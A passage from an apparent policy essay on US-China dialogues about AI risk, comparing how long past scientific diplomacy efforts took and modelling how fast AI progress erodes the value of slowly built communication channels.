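- Interviews with the staff of Bessent and He could establish whom they consulted, and when. Asking only the scholars would not be enough, since most of them will remember being helpful.
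- The definition of an incident is a test still to come. If the governments soon adopt one that closely follows an earlier unofficial proposal, the second interpretation becomes more likely. If officials start from nothing and take a year, the first does.

Comparing years can't yet settle whether trusted links must be built years ahead. Unofficial dialogues took place in both 2025 and 2026, but official talks stopped in 2025 and resumed in 2026, when there was also a shared AI shock. The comparison lacks a case in which a shared AI shock came without any earlier dialogue.

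Events after September give the defenders some support. On 10 November, Bessent described his plans for a direct channel for serious incidents but did not say whether it was operational, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was for the two governments to begin discussing how each sees the risks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had begun that conversation seven years earlier. Fear and authority produced an agreement in less than six months, but not the shared concepts people would need to use it.

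### The time needed and the time available

The cases differ mostly in what was missing at the start.

| Case | What people mainly had to build | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | Personal trust and new ideas | 5 years to the black-box proposal, 15 to the missile-defence treaty |
| Seismic experts | Tested methods | 20 years to a treaty, with long waits for governments |
| US-China nuclear laboratories | Personal trust, methods and official permission | About 4 years to a joint demonstration |
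| Brookings and Tsinghua | Shared terms | 4 years and 10 months to a glossary |
| IDAIS | A common position among well-known scientists | 5 months to the red-lines statement |
| Geneva talks | An agreed agenda | 6 months from the leaders' decision, without success |
| September 2026 agreement | Authority | 5 to 6 months from the Mythos announcement |

Capabilities can change a great deal in that time. If the length of the tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every four months, it grows about 2.6 times in five and a half months. In the 58 months that the glossary took, it would double 14 or 15 times. AI that could do one-hour tasks at the start could do tasks of about 23,000 hours by the end, or more than 11 years of full-time work. The trend can't be relied on to last that long, but experts who started defining a term in 2026 and took five years might find that it described systems no longer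 in use.

The longer a new link takes to build, the more likely it is to miss the decision it is meant for. In a simple model, suppose that decision could come at any time, at a constant rate of *h* per year, and the link takes *L* years to build. The chance that the link is ready in time is then e^(−*hL*). The table uses two invented rates. The decision has an even chance of coming within about three and a half years at *h* = 0.2, and within about 17 months at *h* = 0.5.

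| Time to build the link | Ready in time if *h* = 0.2 | Ready in time if *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 90% | 78% |
| 2 years | 67% | 37% |
| 5 years | 37% | 8% |
| 20 years | 2% | Almost 0 |

In the earlier invented example, a channel had a gain of 1.2 in 10,000 and an expected harm of 0.4 in 10,000. If the channel takes five years to build and *h* is 0.2, the gain falls to about 0.44, barely more than the harm. If *h* is 0.5, the gain falls to about 0.1 and the channel does more harm than good. So people who expect dangerous AI soon can't consistently argue that trust takes many years to build and that a new dialogue is urgent, unless the dialogue can do something useful much earlier.

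The model probably underestimates the value of links that form too late for the first crisis, because there will probably be more than one important decision. Such links could still help with the negotiations that follow, as the seismologists did when governments finally wanted a test ban. But the model also overestimates how long links stay useful, because people leave. If 15% of a dialogue's members leave each year and nobody replaces them, 44% remain after five years. Officials change jobs even faster, and a new president can replace most of those on the American side at once.

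Short timelines favour existing links over new ones, because their members have already been chosen and have had time to build trust. A group that has met since 2019 could spend three months on a list of reportable incidents, while a new group might spend that time choosing its members. The exception is a link that existing dialogues don't provide, such as one between security engineers at American and Chinese AI companies. Those engineers could start with a narrow task that needs little personal trust, and someone both sides already know could introduce them. They would still need permission to talk, and they might lose it even if the work went well. The nuclear laboratory exchange ended after four years of good work.
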